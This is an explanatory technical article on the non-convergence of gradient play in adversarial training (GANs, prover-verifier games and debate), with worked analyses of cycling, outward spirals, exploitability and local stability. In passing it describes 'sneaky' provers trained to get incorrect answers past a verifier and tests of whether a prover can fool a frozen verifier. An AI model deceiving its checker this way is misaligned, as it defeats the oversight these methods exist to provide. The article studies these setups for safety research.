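# Non-convergence of gradient descent in adversarial two-player training

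## What is being trained, and what convergence would mean

Adversarial two-player training trains two machine-learning models against each other. Each model adjusts its parameters in small gradient steps to do better against the other, which is changing at the same time. Researchers have used this method to train image generators, and safety researchers have proposed using it to make AI systems give honest or checkable answers. The argument for the safety proposals is that the honest strategy wins at equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone. Even if that is true, gradient steps may not reach the equilibrium.

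*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by debate, and treated the equilibria of the game separately from whether training would reach them. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would be honest at every equilibrium. They also hoped that some version of gradient descent would find one, but knew of no theory explaining why it should. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reported that earlier work had analysed the game and largely ignored the training. It notes that a winning strategy may exist without the learner being able to find it.

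### Three systems

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce data that resemble a training set, most often images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the original design, in which a generator G turns random noise z into a sample, and a discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs the probability D(x) that it is real. The discriminator is trained to maximise the average of log D(x) over real data plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated data, while the generator is trained to minimise the same quantity. At the equilibrium, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence to this point, but their proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update and that each update changes the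 generator's probability distribution directly. In their experiments, they took one discriminator step per generator step and adjusted network weights instead.

In a prover-verifier game, a verifier with limited abilities has to answer a question, and a more powerful prover sends it a message arguing for a particular answer, right or wrong. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used small images containing a single coloured plus sign. The verifier could process only part of each image, so it depended on the prover's advice about where to look. When the image held no plus of the colour the prover was arguing for, the prover learned to point to the most misleading patch, and the verifier learned to reject it. After training both networks, the experimenters froze the verifier and trained the prover further to see whether it could fool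 it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models, with small verifiers, "helpful" provers rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and "sneaky" provers rewarded for incorrect ones.

Debate has two trained players and a judge who usually does not train. The players answer a question and take turns making statements, then the judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues had human judges in mind, but in their one experiment the judge was an image classifier, which they trained in advance and then fixed. They argued that training the judge and debaters together would presuppose knowledge of the truth, which debate is meant to do without. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also used a frozen judge, a smaller language model that ruled on one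 player's solution to a mathematics problem after reading the other player's critique. In that experiment, a single set of weights played both roles, and gradients from both roles updated it. The usual picture of two separate parameter vectors trained against each other is therefore an idealisation of how people train debaters.

### Games and their equilibria

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. A single function f(x, y) then describes the game, with the first player choosing x to minimise f and the second choosing y to maximise it. Kenton and colleagues give the solver a reward of r and the critic 1 − r. These rewards sum to one, but the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one because adding a constant to a player's payoff doesn't change its incentives. Their penalty for overlong critiques means this equivalence is not quite exact. In a general-sum game, each player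 has its own loss, and their goals may partly align. In Anil and colleagues' game, for example, the prover always argues for "yes" and the verifier is trained to answer correctly, so they cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no. GANs are often not zero-sum in practice either. Early in training, a confident discriminator leaves the generator with almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). This keeps the same resting point, but the two losses no longer sum to zero.

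A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. At a Nash equilibrium, both players are best-responding, so neither gains by changing its own strategy alone. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader first commits to a strategy, anticipating the follower's best response, and the follower then plays that response.

Whether a guarantee holds can depend on whether the game is analyzed with Nash or Stackelberg equilibria. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier moves first, committing to its strategy before it sees the question, every Stackelberg equilibrium is a reliable way of checking proofs. The Nash equilibria include these good outcomes, but also a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover. Neither player can fix this alone, because the prover gains nothing by sending proofs that the verifier ignores, and as long as the messages contain no proof,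 the verifier has no reason to read them. Training could converge to this useless equilibrium.

### The update rule, and why intuition from ordinary training fails

Gradient descent-ascent is the obvious way to train such a pair. With a learning rate η, each round computes

new x = x − η · ∂f/∂x, measured at (x, y)

new y = y + η · ∂f/∂y, measured at (x, y)

These are simultaneous updates, because both players move from the same old parameters. With alternating updates, the second player computes its gradient at (new x, y), after the first has moved. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) recounts that on the simple objective f(x, y) = xy, simultaneous updates move further and further from the equilibrium at (0, 0), while alternating updates stay bounded and cycle forever.

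Neither result would be possible in ordinary training. When a model has a single loss, small enough gradient steps keep lowering it, so the model cannot return to where it started. In a game, the first player's step lowers f and the second player's step raises it. On f = xy, the first player moves in the direction −y and the second in the direction x, so their combined movement is always at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium. This movement is not the gradient of any single function. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) describes three practical consequences. Convergence is no longer guaranteed in general, because the players can cycle. Where training does converge, the rotation may force learning rates so small that it takes too long. There is also no longer a single number whose fall shows that training is making progress.

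Much of the theory assumes that f is convex-concave: for any fixed y it curves upward or is flat in x, and for any fixed x it curves downward or is flat in y. Under that assumption, a point where neither player gains from a small change is a true Nash equilibrium. Cycles can still occur, since xy satisfies the assumption. The GAN objective is convex-concave when the players choose a probability distribution and a discriminating function, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that the game converges if both can be updated directly in that form. But an objective written in terms of neural network weights is generally not convex-concave, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a Nash equilibrium may then not exist.

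### Five ways for training to end

The goal is convergence to an equilibrium. Training may instead cycle, as alternating updates do on the objective xy, or diverge, as simultaneous updates do on the same objective. It may also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, or collapse.

Convergence to the wrong point is harder to notice than cycling or divergence, because the parameters stop moving, as they do when training succeeds. Gradients reflect only the effects of small changes, so both players' gradients can vanish at a point where one of them would gain from a large change of strategy. For example, a debater might have found the best wording for a poor line of argument. In odder cases, one player would gain even from a small change, but the other's reactions keep training at that point.

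Collapse means that one player's behaviour shrinks to something degenerate, or that the contest becomes so lopsided that neither player learns from it. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) helps to explain the best-known case, mode collapse, by proving that an optimal generator against a fixed discriminator can map every noise input to the single image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Collapse can also overlap with cycling. In a toy example that Barnett reproduces, the data form several separate clusters, and the generator produces one cluster at a time, moving to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one.

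### Matching pennies: the last iterate and the average

Two players, a matcher and a mismatcher, each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins one point from the mismatcher if the sides agree and loses one point to the mismatcher if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher's expected winnings are (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The only Nash equilibrium is p = q = 0.5, where both players' expected winnings are zero.

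Suppose training has reached p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. The matcher is playing badly, but both players still win half the time, as they would at equilibrium, so win rates don't reveal the problem. Exploitability, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, does reveal it. The matcher can gain nothing, because the mismatcher shows heads and tails equally often. The mismatcher could win nine rounds in ten by always showing tails, for an expected gain of 0.8 points per round, so exploitability is 0.8. In general it is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, which is zero only at the equilibrium.

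Suppose both players now take one simultaneous gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05. The matcher's strategy is the one that needs correcting, but it doesn't change, because the matcher's gradient is zero against a fair coin. The mismatcher is already playing its equilibrium strategy, but it moves from q = 0.5 to 0.42 to exploit the matcher's bias toward heads. Exploitability rises to 0.96, so the pair is further from equilibrium than before, even though each player followed its own gradient correctly.

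If the players went round in a circle, they would pass through the (p, q) points (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) in turn. Exploitability is 0.8 at each of these points but zero at their average, (0.5, 0.5). So the average iterate, which is the average of the strategies visited during training, is at the equilibrium even though the last iterate, the strategies at the moment training stops, is not. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) simulate 5,000 steps of a form of gradient descent on matching pennies and show that play spirals outward to the edge of the range of possible strategies while its running average converges to the equilibrium.

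Guarantees for the average iterate usually rely on regret, which is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned over the whole run than the player did, against the same opposing moves. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that in zero-sum matrix games, the exploitability of the average iterate equals the players' total regret divided by the number of rounds. Any learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds therefore brings the average iterate to equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one.

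This would matter less if developers could deploy the average. They can for a coin-flipping strategy, since averaging two probabilities gives another probability. But averaging the weights of two neural networks does not in general give a network that behaves like a mixture of the two. To get the mixture, a developer has to keep the earlier models and draw one at random for each use. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) acknowledges that its own guarantee requires storing past policies. In practice, developers deploy the last iterate. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a study of language models trained against themselves, lists as a limitation that its convergence result covers the average, while practitioners evaluate the final model.

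Exploitability is also harder to obtain for large models than for the coin game, because nobody can compute the exact best response to a neural network. The usual substitute, which *Approximate exploitability* (2020) sets out, is to freeze one player and train the other against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues' test of their frozen verifier works the same way. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the newly trained opponent finds a way to win, the frozen player was exploitable, but if it finds none, a better opponent might still have done so. Safety arguments need an upper bound, which is harder to establish. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case whose first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that no opponent could gain much, including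 opponents that training never found.

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces outputs and takes gradient steps that make well-rewarded outputs more likely. When training language models, trainers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, often the model as it was before this stage of training. Such a penalty can stop the cycling, but Savcı (2026) points out in *GARIP* that with a fixed reference, play converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

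## Exact analysis of simple zero-sum games: cycles and outward spirals

The game with objective f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to minimise f and the other chooses y to maximise it, is simple enough to solve by hand. Its only equilibrium is (0, 0), because whenever one player's value is nonzero, the other can gain without limit by moving in the right direction. The problems gradient descent has in this game also occur in larger ones, where they are harder to see.

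### Simultaneous updates spiral outward

If both players adjust continuously instead of in steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. The point (x, y) therefore circles the origin at a constant distance, completing a lap every 2π units of time.

With simultaneous steps of size h, the new x is x − hy and the new y is y + hx. Squaring and adding these gives (1 + h²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the distance grows about 1.64 times in 100 steps and about 145 times in 1,000.

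Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain this geometrically. The continuous path is a circle, and each gradient step follows the tangent, which lies outside the circle. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, calls the gap between gradient steps and the continuous path "discretisation drift". When a single model descends towards a minimum, small errors do little harm because the gradient keeps moving it back towards the minimum. On xy, the gradients never move the pair towards equilibrium, so the errors accumulate.

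A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't stop it from growing. With h = 0.01, the pair needs 10,000 steps to travel as far around as it did in 1,000 steps of 0.1, and by then its distance has grown by a factor of 1.65 instead of 145. The distance doubles about every 13,900 steps, compared with every 140 steps at h = 0.1.

Shrinking the step size h during training doesn't bring the pair closer to equilibrium either, because each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h², which is always greater than one. With the common schedule h = 1/√t, the factor at step t is (t + 1)/t. These factors multiply to n + 1 after n steps, so the distance grows by a factor of √(n + 1). With h = 1/t, the distance levels off at a little under twice its starting value, and the pair keeps circling ever more slowly.

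### Alternating updates cycle

With alternating updates, the second player responds to the new x, so the new y is y + h(x − hy), or hx + (1 − h²)y. The matrix of this update has rows (1, −h) and (h, 1 − h²), and its determinant is (1 − h²) + h² = 1. The determinant is the factor by which the update scales areas, so a region of starting points keeps its area during training. Under simultaneous updates the determinant is 1 + h², so the area grows by that factor at each step.

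Constant area does not by itself keep the pair nearby, because a cloud can stretch into a long thin streak without changing its area. What confines the pair is that alternating updates preserve the quantity x² − hxy + y². To check this, write X and Y for the new values:

X² + hXy = X(X + hy) = Xx = x² − hxy

Y² − hXY = Y(Y − hX) = Yy = y² + hXy

Adding the two lines and cancelling hXy gives X² − hXY + Y² = x² − hxy + y², so each update preserves this quantity. For any h below 2, the points with a given value of the quantity form an ellipse around the origin, and the pair stays on the ellipse where it starts. If it starts at (1, 0) with h = 0.1, its distance from equilibrium always stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

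Bailey and colleagues proved the general version for games in which each player controls a vector of unrestricted numbers and the payoff is a matrix product of the two vectors. Alternating updates preserve volume at any learning rate. If the learning rates are small enough relative to the matrix, the players' distance from equilibrium also stays between two positive bounds, so they neither escape nor converge. Poincaré's 1890 recurrence theorem then implies that, from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often. Their condition on the learning rates, which for xy is h ≤ 2, should be a strict inequality. At h = 2 the preserved quantity is (x − y)², which can stay constant while x and y grow without bound. From (1, 0), for example, play moves to (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and continues outward.

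Bailey and colleagues also showed that when a player uses alternating gradient steps, its regret against any fixed strategy is at most the squared distance between its starting point and that strategy, divided by its learning rate. This bound holds for any opponent and any length of training. It helps that alternating play counts each of the opponent's strategies twice, once against the player's old strategy and once after the player has adjusted, so the player earns half its payoffs after it has reacted to the opponent's strategy.

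Bailey and colleagues note that people who train neural networks often alternate the players' updates to avoid storing the old parameters. On xy, alternating also turns the outward spiral of simultaneous updates into a cycle, with no extra computation. To reach the equilibrium, the players need a rule that turns each step inward, as the extragradient method does.

### Games over probabilities: recurrence and drift to the boundary

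In matching pennies, the players choose probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. An outward spiral therefore reaches a boundary, where a player gives some option a probability of zero.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned, then plays the mixture that maximises this total minus a penalty. The usual penalties discourage extreme probabilities, and different penalties give different rules, including a form of gradient ascent. The paper proves that in continuous time, play is recurrent in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all their options. This holds even if the players use different penalties. The proof, like the one for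 alternating updates on xy, combines preserved volume with a quantity that stays constant.

In matching pennies, this quantity has a simple form under multiplicative weights, the best-known rule in the family. Continuous-time play keeps the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant, where p and q are the two players' probabilities of showing heads. The product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so players who start away from equilibrium never reach it.

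Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that play behaves differently when no equilibrium uses every option. The probabilities of options that appear in no equilibrium fall to zero, and play keeps moving among mixtures of the rest. It settles at a single point only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomising. In debate, if both players were honest at every equilibrium, as Irving and colleagues hoped, dishonest options would disappear even if play circulated among honest ones forever. But the theorem assumes that players adjust the probability of every option directly and know every option's exact payoff, which is far from how anyone trains a language model.

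Real training runs in discrete steps. At each step, multiplicative weights multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of ε times its payoff, where ε is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that when the game has an interior equilibrium, this rule moves play away from equilibrium and towards the boundary. They showed that this also happens when the players use different or decreasing step sizes, or other rules from the same family. In games without an interior equilibrium, they found that play under multiplicative weights still converges to the set of options that the equilibria use, as it does in continuous time.

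Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved the drift for constant step sizes, however small. In matching pennies, Cheung's argument amounts to showing that each step lowers the product that continuous-time play would hold constant. For example, starting from p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, one step with ε = 0.1 leaves p unchanged and moves q to 0.46, which lowers the product from 0.0225 to about 0.0224. The decrease is small, but the product never rises again and eventually approaches zero. From some point on, at least one player is always nearly certain to show a particular side of the coin. Exploitability, which starts at 0.8 and has a maximum of 2, then stays close to or above 1.

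Cheung also proved that if the only equilibrium is interior and the step is small enough, at least two of the probabilities fall almost to zero and recover infinitely often, so play does not come to rest at the boundary. If training stopped at an arbitrary late moment, at least one option would have a probability near zero, even though the equilibrium uses every option.

*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights does not even stay within a reasonable range of equilibrium. The theorem's assumptions exclude rock-paper-scissors, but the 2018 results already cover that game because it has an interior equilibrium.

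Noise has a similar effect to finite steps. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) keeps time continuous but adds continual random shocks to the payoffs that players observe. For a broad class of penalties, including the one behind multiplicative weights, the shocks destroy recurrence. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, play drifts towards the boundary on average. In any game, play can converge only to an equilibrium in which no player randomises, and matching pennies has none. This matters for neural networks because they are trained in finite steps, using noisy gradients estimated from random samples of data. However, the shocks in the theorem never fade, whereas trainers can reduce noise by using larger samples or smaller steps.

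### Why averages can converge when play does not

These results are consistent with the classical result that learning rules with low regret converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, because the classical result concerns average strategies. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used it to give a short proof that every finite zero-sum game has optimal strategies for both players.

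When two players learn against each other in a zero-sum game, their total regret divided by the number of rounds, T, equals the exploitability of their average strategies, a link that Cai and colleagues describe. Adding the two regrets cancels the players' actual payoffs, because whatever one player won the other lost. This leaves the sum of what each player's best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's whole sequence of strategies. Expected payoffs are linear in probabilities, so playing a fixed strategy against that sequence earns the same as playing it T times against the sequence's average. Dividing the sum by T therefore gives the exploitability of the two average strategies.

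This argument does not require play to converge. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that convergent, recurrent and even chaotic play can have equally low regret. In their continuous-time setting, play keeps returning to its starting point even though average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, which is faster than discrete-time rules can guarantee in the worst case. A developer therefore cannot infer from low regret whether the current strategies are near equilibrium.

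Freund and Schapire's regret bound assumes a finite number of options, losses between 0 and 1, and a step size chosen to suit the number of rounds, T. With n options, the learner's average loss then exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T, which is about 0.012 for two options and 10,000 rounds. Cheung stresses that the step size has to depend on T. With a constant step size ε, the standard analysis guarantees only that average regret falls to roughly the size of ε, not that the averages reach equilibrium.

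The xy game shows why these conditions matter. Each simultaneous step changes x by −hy, so the sum of the y values visited is the total change in x divided by −h. The sum of the x values follows from the change in y in the same way. The distance of the average iterate from equilibrium is therefore the distance between the start and end points, divided by h times the number of steps. With h = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the end point is so far away that even the average iterate is about 1.44 times as far from equilibrium as the starting point. This is possible because the strategies in this game are unbounded.

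With a step size of h = 1/√n for a run of n steps, the last iterate is always farther from equilibrium than the starting point, by a factor of at most about 1.65. The average approaches equilibrium as n grows, because its distance from equilibrium is at most 2.65/√n times the starting distance. That factor is 0.27 for 100 steps and 0.027 for 10,000. Alternating updates don't need the step size tuned to the length of the run, because the last iterate stays on its ellipse. After 1,000 alternating steps of size 0.1 from (1, 0), both coordinates of the average are within about 0.02 of zero.

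Averages can also converge under constant steps when strategies are bounded, but the findings differ with the size of the game and the order of updates. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras proved that averages converge under simultaneous gradient steps of any fixed size when each player has two options, and their experiments suggested that this extends to larger games. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt that extension in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*. They tested simultaneous and alternating updates on random games with between 10 × 20 and 60 × 120 options, using a fixed step of 0.01 for a million steps. The exploitability of the averages fell in proportion to 1/T under alternating updates, while simultaneous updates did not converge.

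Nan and colleagues also proved the 1/T rate for alternating updates in games with an interior equilibrium, provided the step is small enough. In their simulation of rock-paper-scissors, the players' strategies repeatedly hit the boundary at first, and each collision reduces a measure of energy similar to the quantity that alternating updates preserve on xy. The orbit shrinks until it fits inside the boundary. After that, the energy stops falling and the strategies cycle without hitting the boundary again, so the last iterate does not converge.

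### From probabilities to network weights

The argument for averages requires payoffs to be linear in whatever the players average. Payoffs are linear in probabilities but usually not in network weights, even for a model with one weight. Suppose a model shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 10 it almost always shows heads, and at w = −2 it does so about 12% of the time. Choosing between these two models at random gives heads 56% of the time. Averaging their weights gives a model with w = 4, which shows heads 98% of the time.

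If a network has more than one layer, averaging the weights of two models that give the same outputs can produce a model that gives different ones. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), returns zero for every input.

The outward spiral also depends on the form of the objective. The function xy has no curvature in either player's own variable, so each player's gradient depends only on the opponent's variable. Changing the objective to xy + (c/2)(x² − y²) gives each player a mild incentive to return to zero. A simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − hc)² + h². With h = 0.1, this factor falls below one once c exceeds about 0.05, and the players spiral inward.

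Exact analysis proves that two players can each follow their gradient correctly and still move away from equilibrium, and it identifies the cause. It cannot establish how often this governs the training of large models, which has to be measured because it depends on the balance between rotation and curvature where those models end up. Rosca found that continuous-time models corrected for discretisation drift can describe instabilities in two-player training, so the mechanism is not confined to games that can be solved by hand.

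## Local stability analysis: which points gradient play can settle on

Unlike the game xy, the game between two neural networks can't be solved by hand. Local stability analysis instead approximates the objective to second order around a stationary point, where both players' gradients are zero. It then uses this much simpler game to work out whether players who start slightly off the point return to it.

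Suppose each player controls one number and the stationary point is the origin. Three second derivatives of f then matter: a = ∂²f/∂x², b = ∂²f/∂x∂y and d = ∂²f/∂y². With very small steps, the players move at these rates:

rate of change of x = −ax − by

rate of change of y = bx + dy

The matrix of coefficients, with rows (−a, −b) and (b, d), is the Jacobian of the dynamics. Its eigenvalues are in general complex. If their real parts are negative, the players approach the point, and if any real part is positive, almost every nearby start leads away from it. The imaginary parts give the speed of rotation. When each player controls a single number, both real parts are negative exactly when the trace, d − a, is negative and the determinant, b² − ad, is positive. When the players control vectors, the same eigenvalue test applies to a larger matrix.

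With finite steps, convergence also depends on the step size. A step of size h multiplies the part of the displacement belonging to an eigenvalue r + si by 1 + h(r + si), which shrinks it only if r is negative and h is below 2|r|/(r² + s²). On xy, r is zero, so no step size works. Even when r is negative, strong rotation requires a very small step. Balduzzi and colleagues tried a game with eigenvalues −1 ± 10i, for which the limit is about 0.02. Gradient descent converged very slowly at a step of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged fast at 0.1. The best step size for this game reduces the distance to the equilibrium by only about half a percent per step, whereas without the rotation a single step of size 1 would reach it.

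The order of updates can also affect convergence. Rosca gives a game in which simultaneous updates with a step of 0.2 diverge and alternating updates with the same step converge. The eigenvalues in this game have real parts of exactly zero, so small effects of the update order decide the outcome. Even the alternating updates move the players less than 0.02% closer to the equilibrium per step.

### Separating curvature from rotation

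Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. For the Jacobian above, the symmetric part has rows (−a, 0) and (0, d), and the antisymmetric part has rows (0, −b) and (b, 0). So in a zero-sum game, the symmetric part contains each player's own curvature, and the antisymmetric part contains the interaction between the players.

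Balduzzi and colleagues used this split to identify two kinds of game that are easy to solve, though most games are a mix of the two. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the players are in effect descending a single function, and ordinary training theory applies. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, as on xy, the players circle without changing the squared length of their joint gradient. Under mild conditions, they reach an equilibrium if they descend that squared length instead.

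Their method for mixed games, symplectic gradient adjustment, replaces the players' usual joint step v with v + λAv, where A is the antisymmetric part and λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction is always at right angles to v. On xy, v is (−y, x) and Av is (−x, −y), which points straight at the equilibrium. Computing the correction takes about two extra backward passes through the networks per step. It may also raise a player's own loss, which Balduzzi and colleagues accept because their aim is to find a stable point.

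The adjustment can converge to a bad point if λ has the wrong sign. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game with strong rotation around a point where each player is doing as badly as it locally can. Ordinary gradient steps move away from this point, but adjusted steps with almost any positive λ converge to it. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore choose the sign of λ at each step by estimating whether the curvature along that step is attracting or repelling. They leave open what happens where the curvature attracts in some directions and repels in others.

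In their test on a small GAN, the data formed 16 clusters. Simultaneous gradient descent produced only some of the clusters and later switched between them, while the adjusted version learned the whole distribution. Rosca later found that results on a larger image GAN depended strongly on λ, and that a correction whose strength is set by the learning rates did better. *MultiLRSGA* (2026), a method for games with any number of players, still uses the split and builds on an antisymmetric correction.

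### Local Nash points and local minimax points

Whether an attracting point is a good place to stop depends on what counts as a solution. A local Nash equilibrium is a point where neither player can gain by making a small change alone. When each player controls one number, a stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium if a is positive and d is negative. Local Nash equilibria may not exist. The function sin(x + y) has none because a and d are equal at each of its stationary points, so one player can always gain.

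In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argued that local Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for most machine learning, because its definition doesn't account for who moves first. In the standard formulation of a GAN, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. When a developer trains a classifier to resist attacks, the attacker responds to the finished classifier. The order doesn't affect the value of a convex-concave game, but it generally does for neural networks.

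Their alternative is the local minimax point, a local version of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which x leads. At such a point, y is a local best response to x, and x cannot do better by a small change once y has adjusted nearby. When each player controls a single number, the test is that d is negative and a − b²/d is positive. The second expression, the Schur complement, is the curvature that x faces after y responds. It adds −b²/d to x's own curvature a, and this term is never negative when d is negative. A local minimax point can therefore have a negative a, which would rule out a local Nash equilibrium. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point.

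Jin and colleagues show that local minimax points can also fail to exist, and that the leader's globally best choice may not be stationary. For f = 0.2xy − cos y, with y confined between −2π and 2π, the leader's best choice is x = 0, to which y can respond equally well with π or −π. But at (0, π) the leader's gradient is not zero, so gradient steps move x away from 0. The choice x = 0 is best because y could respond to that move by jumping to −π, but gradient steps don't make such jumps.

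### Attracting points that are not Nash equilibria

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, compared the local Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game with the points that attract gradient descent-ascent at equal learning rates. They did the same for the optimistic gradient method, which corrects each step using the previous gradient. Their term for local Nash equilibria, "local min-max" points, is easy to confuse with the local minimax points of Jin and colleagues.

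They proved that the three sets are nested. With small enough steps, every local Nash equilibrium is stable under gradient descent-ascent, provided no eigenvalue has a real part of exactly zero, a condition that excludes xy. Every point that is stable under gradient descent-ascent is also stable under the optimistic method. Neither statement holds in reverse, so both methods can settle at points where a player would gain from a small change, and the optimistic method has more such points.

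Gradient play can settle on a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. An example is f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, where x is chosen to minimize f and y to maximize it. With y fixed at 0, moving x away from 0 lowers f, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. But the Jacobian of the gradient flow at the origin has trace −0.75 and determinant 0.11, so the flow converges to the origin from nearby points. When x moves away from 0, y moves in the same direction, and the new value of y pushes x back.

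Daskalakis and Panageas then built a function with several kinds of stationary point and started each method from 10,000 random positions. Gradient descent-ascent reached the one local Nash equilibrium from 78% of them and ended at a point that behaves like the example above from 19%. The optimistic method reached the local Nash equilibrium from 35.4%, the same non-Nash point from 29%, and a second non-Nash point, which repels gradient descent-ascent, from 25.8%. They chose the function to show that both methods can settle on non-Nash points, so the percentages are weak evidence about typical games. In a ten-dimensional test, the optimistic method reached a planted local Nash equilibrium from 87% of starts, compared with 79.3% for gradient descent-ascent.

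These non-Nash points look less arbitrary if we take the order of play into account. In the example, the origin is a local minimax point with x leading, because a − b²/d = −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11 is positive. The second non-Nash point in the experiment, with a = 1, b = 4 and d = 1, is a solution only if y leads. When each player controls a single number, every point that attracts gradient descent-ascent with a negative trace and positive determinant is a local solution for at least one choice of leader. A developer who needs a particular player to lead could still end up at a point that is a solution only when the other player leads.

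With more numbers per player, an attracting point can fail under either order. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) give an example in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. With convenient constants, it is the sum of two separate games:

f = (x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2) + (−x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²)

At the origin, the second player would gain from any small change in y₁ and the first player from any small change in x₂, so the origin is not a local solution, whichever player leads. Both players still settle there at equal learning rates, because the trace is −1 and the determinant is 2 in each half. If one player were frozen and the other nudged and trained alone, the unfrozen player would move away, which would show that the origin is not a solution.

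### A worked example of timescale separation

The same mechanism can make a good point repel. Consider

f(x, y) = −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y²

The origin is stationary but is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0, f is −(3/2)x², which the x player can lower by moving in either direction. It is, however, the Stackelberg equilibrium when x leads. The follower's gradient is 2x − y, so its best response is y = 2x. Substituting this gives f = −(3/2)x² + 4x² − 2x² = x²/2, which the leader minimises at x = 0.

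At equal learning rates, x changes at the rate 3x − 2y and y at the rate 2x − y. The trace is positive (3 − 1 = 2), so the players move away from the solution at the origin.

If y learns t times faster than x, the rate of change of y becomes t(2x − y), and the Jacobian has rows (3, −2) and (2t, −t). Its trace is 3 − t and its determinant is −3t + 4t = t. The determinant is positive for every t > 0, so the origin attracts when the trace is negative, which happens once t exceeds 3.

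| t | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the origin with very small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | moves away without rotating |
| 2 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | spirals outward |
| 3 | ±1.73i | cycles |
| 4 | −0.5 ± 1.94i | spirals inward |
| 9 | −3 and −3 | approaches without rotating |
| 100 | −1.04 and −95.96 | y adjusts almost at once, then x approaches |

If y stays close to its best response 2x, then x changes at the rate 3x − 4x = −x and returns to zero. If y lags, the 3x term dominates and x diverges. The earlier example, −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, has the same kind of point, but its threshold is t = 1/4, so equal learning rates are enough for convergence.

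Too much separation forces x to take very small steps. At t = 9, x can take steps of up to about 0.67 before the updates become unstable. At t = 100, the limit is about 0.02, because y's steps are 100 times larger than x's and overshoot first.

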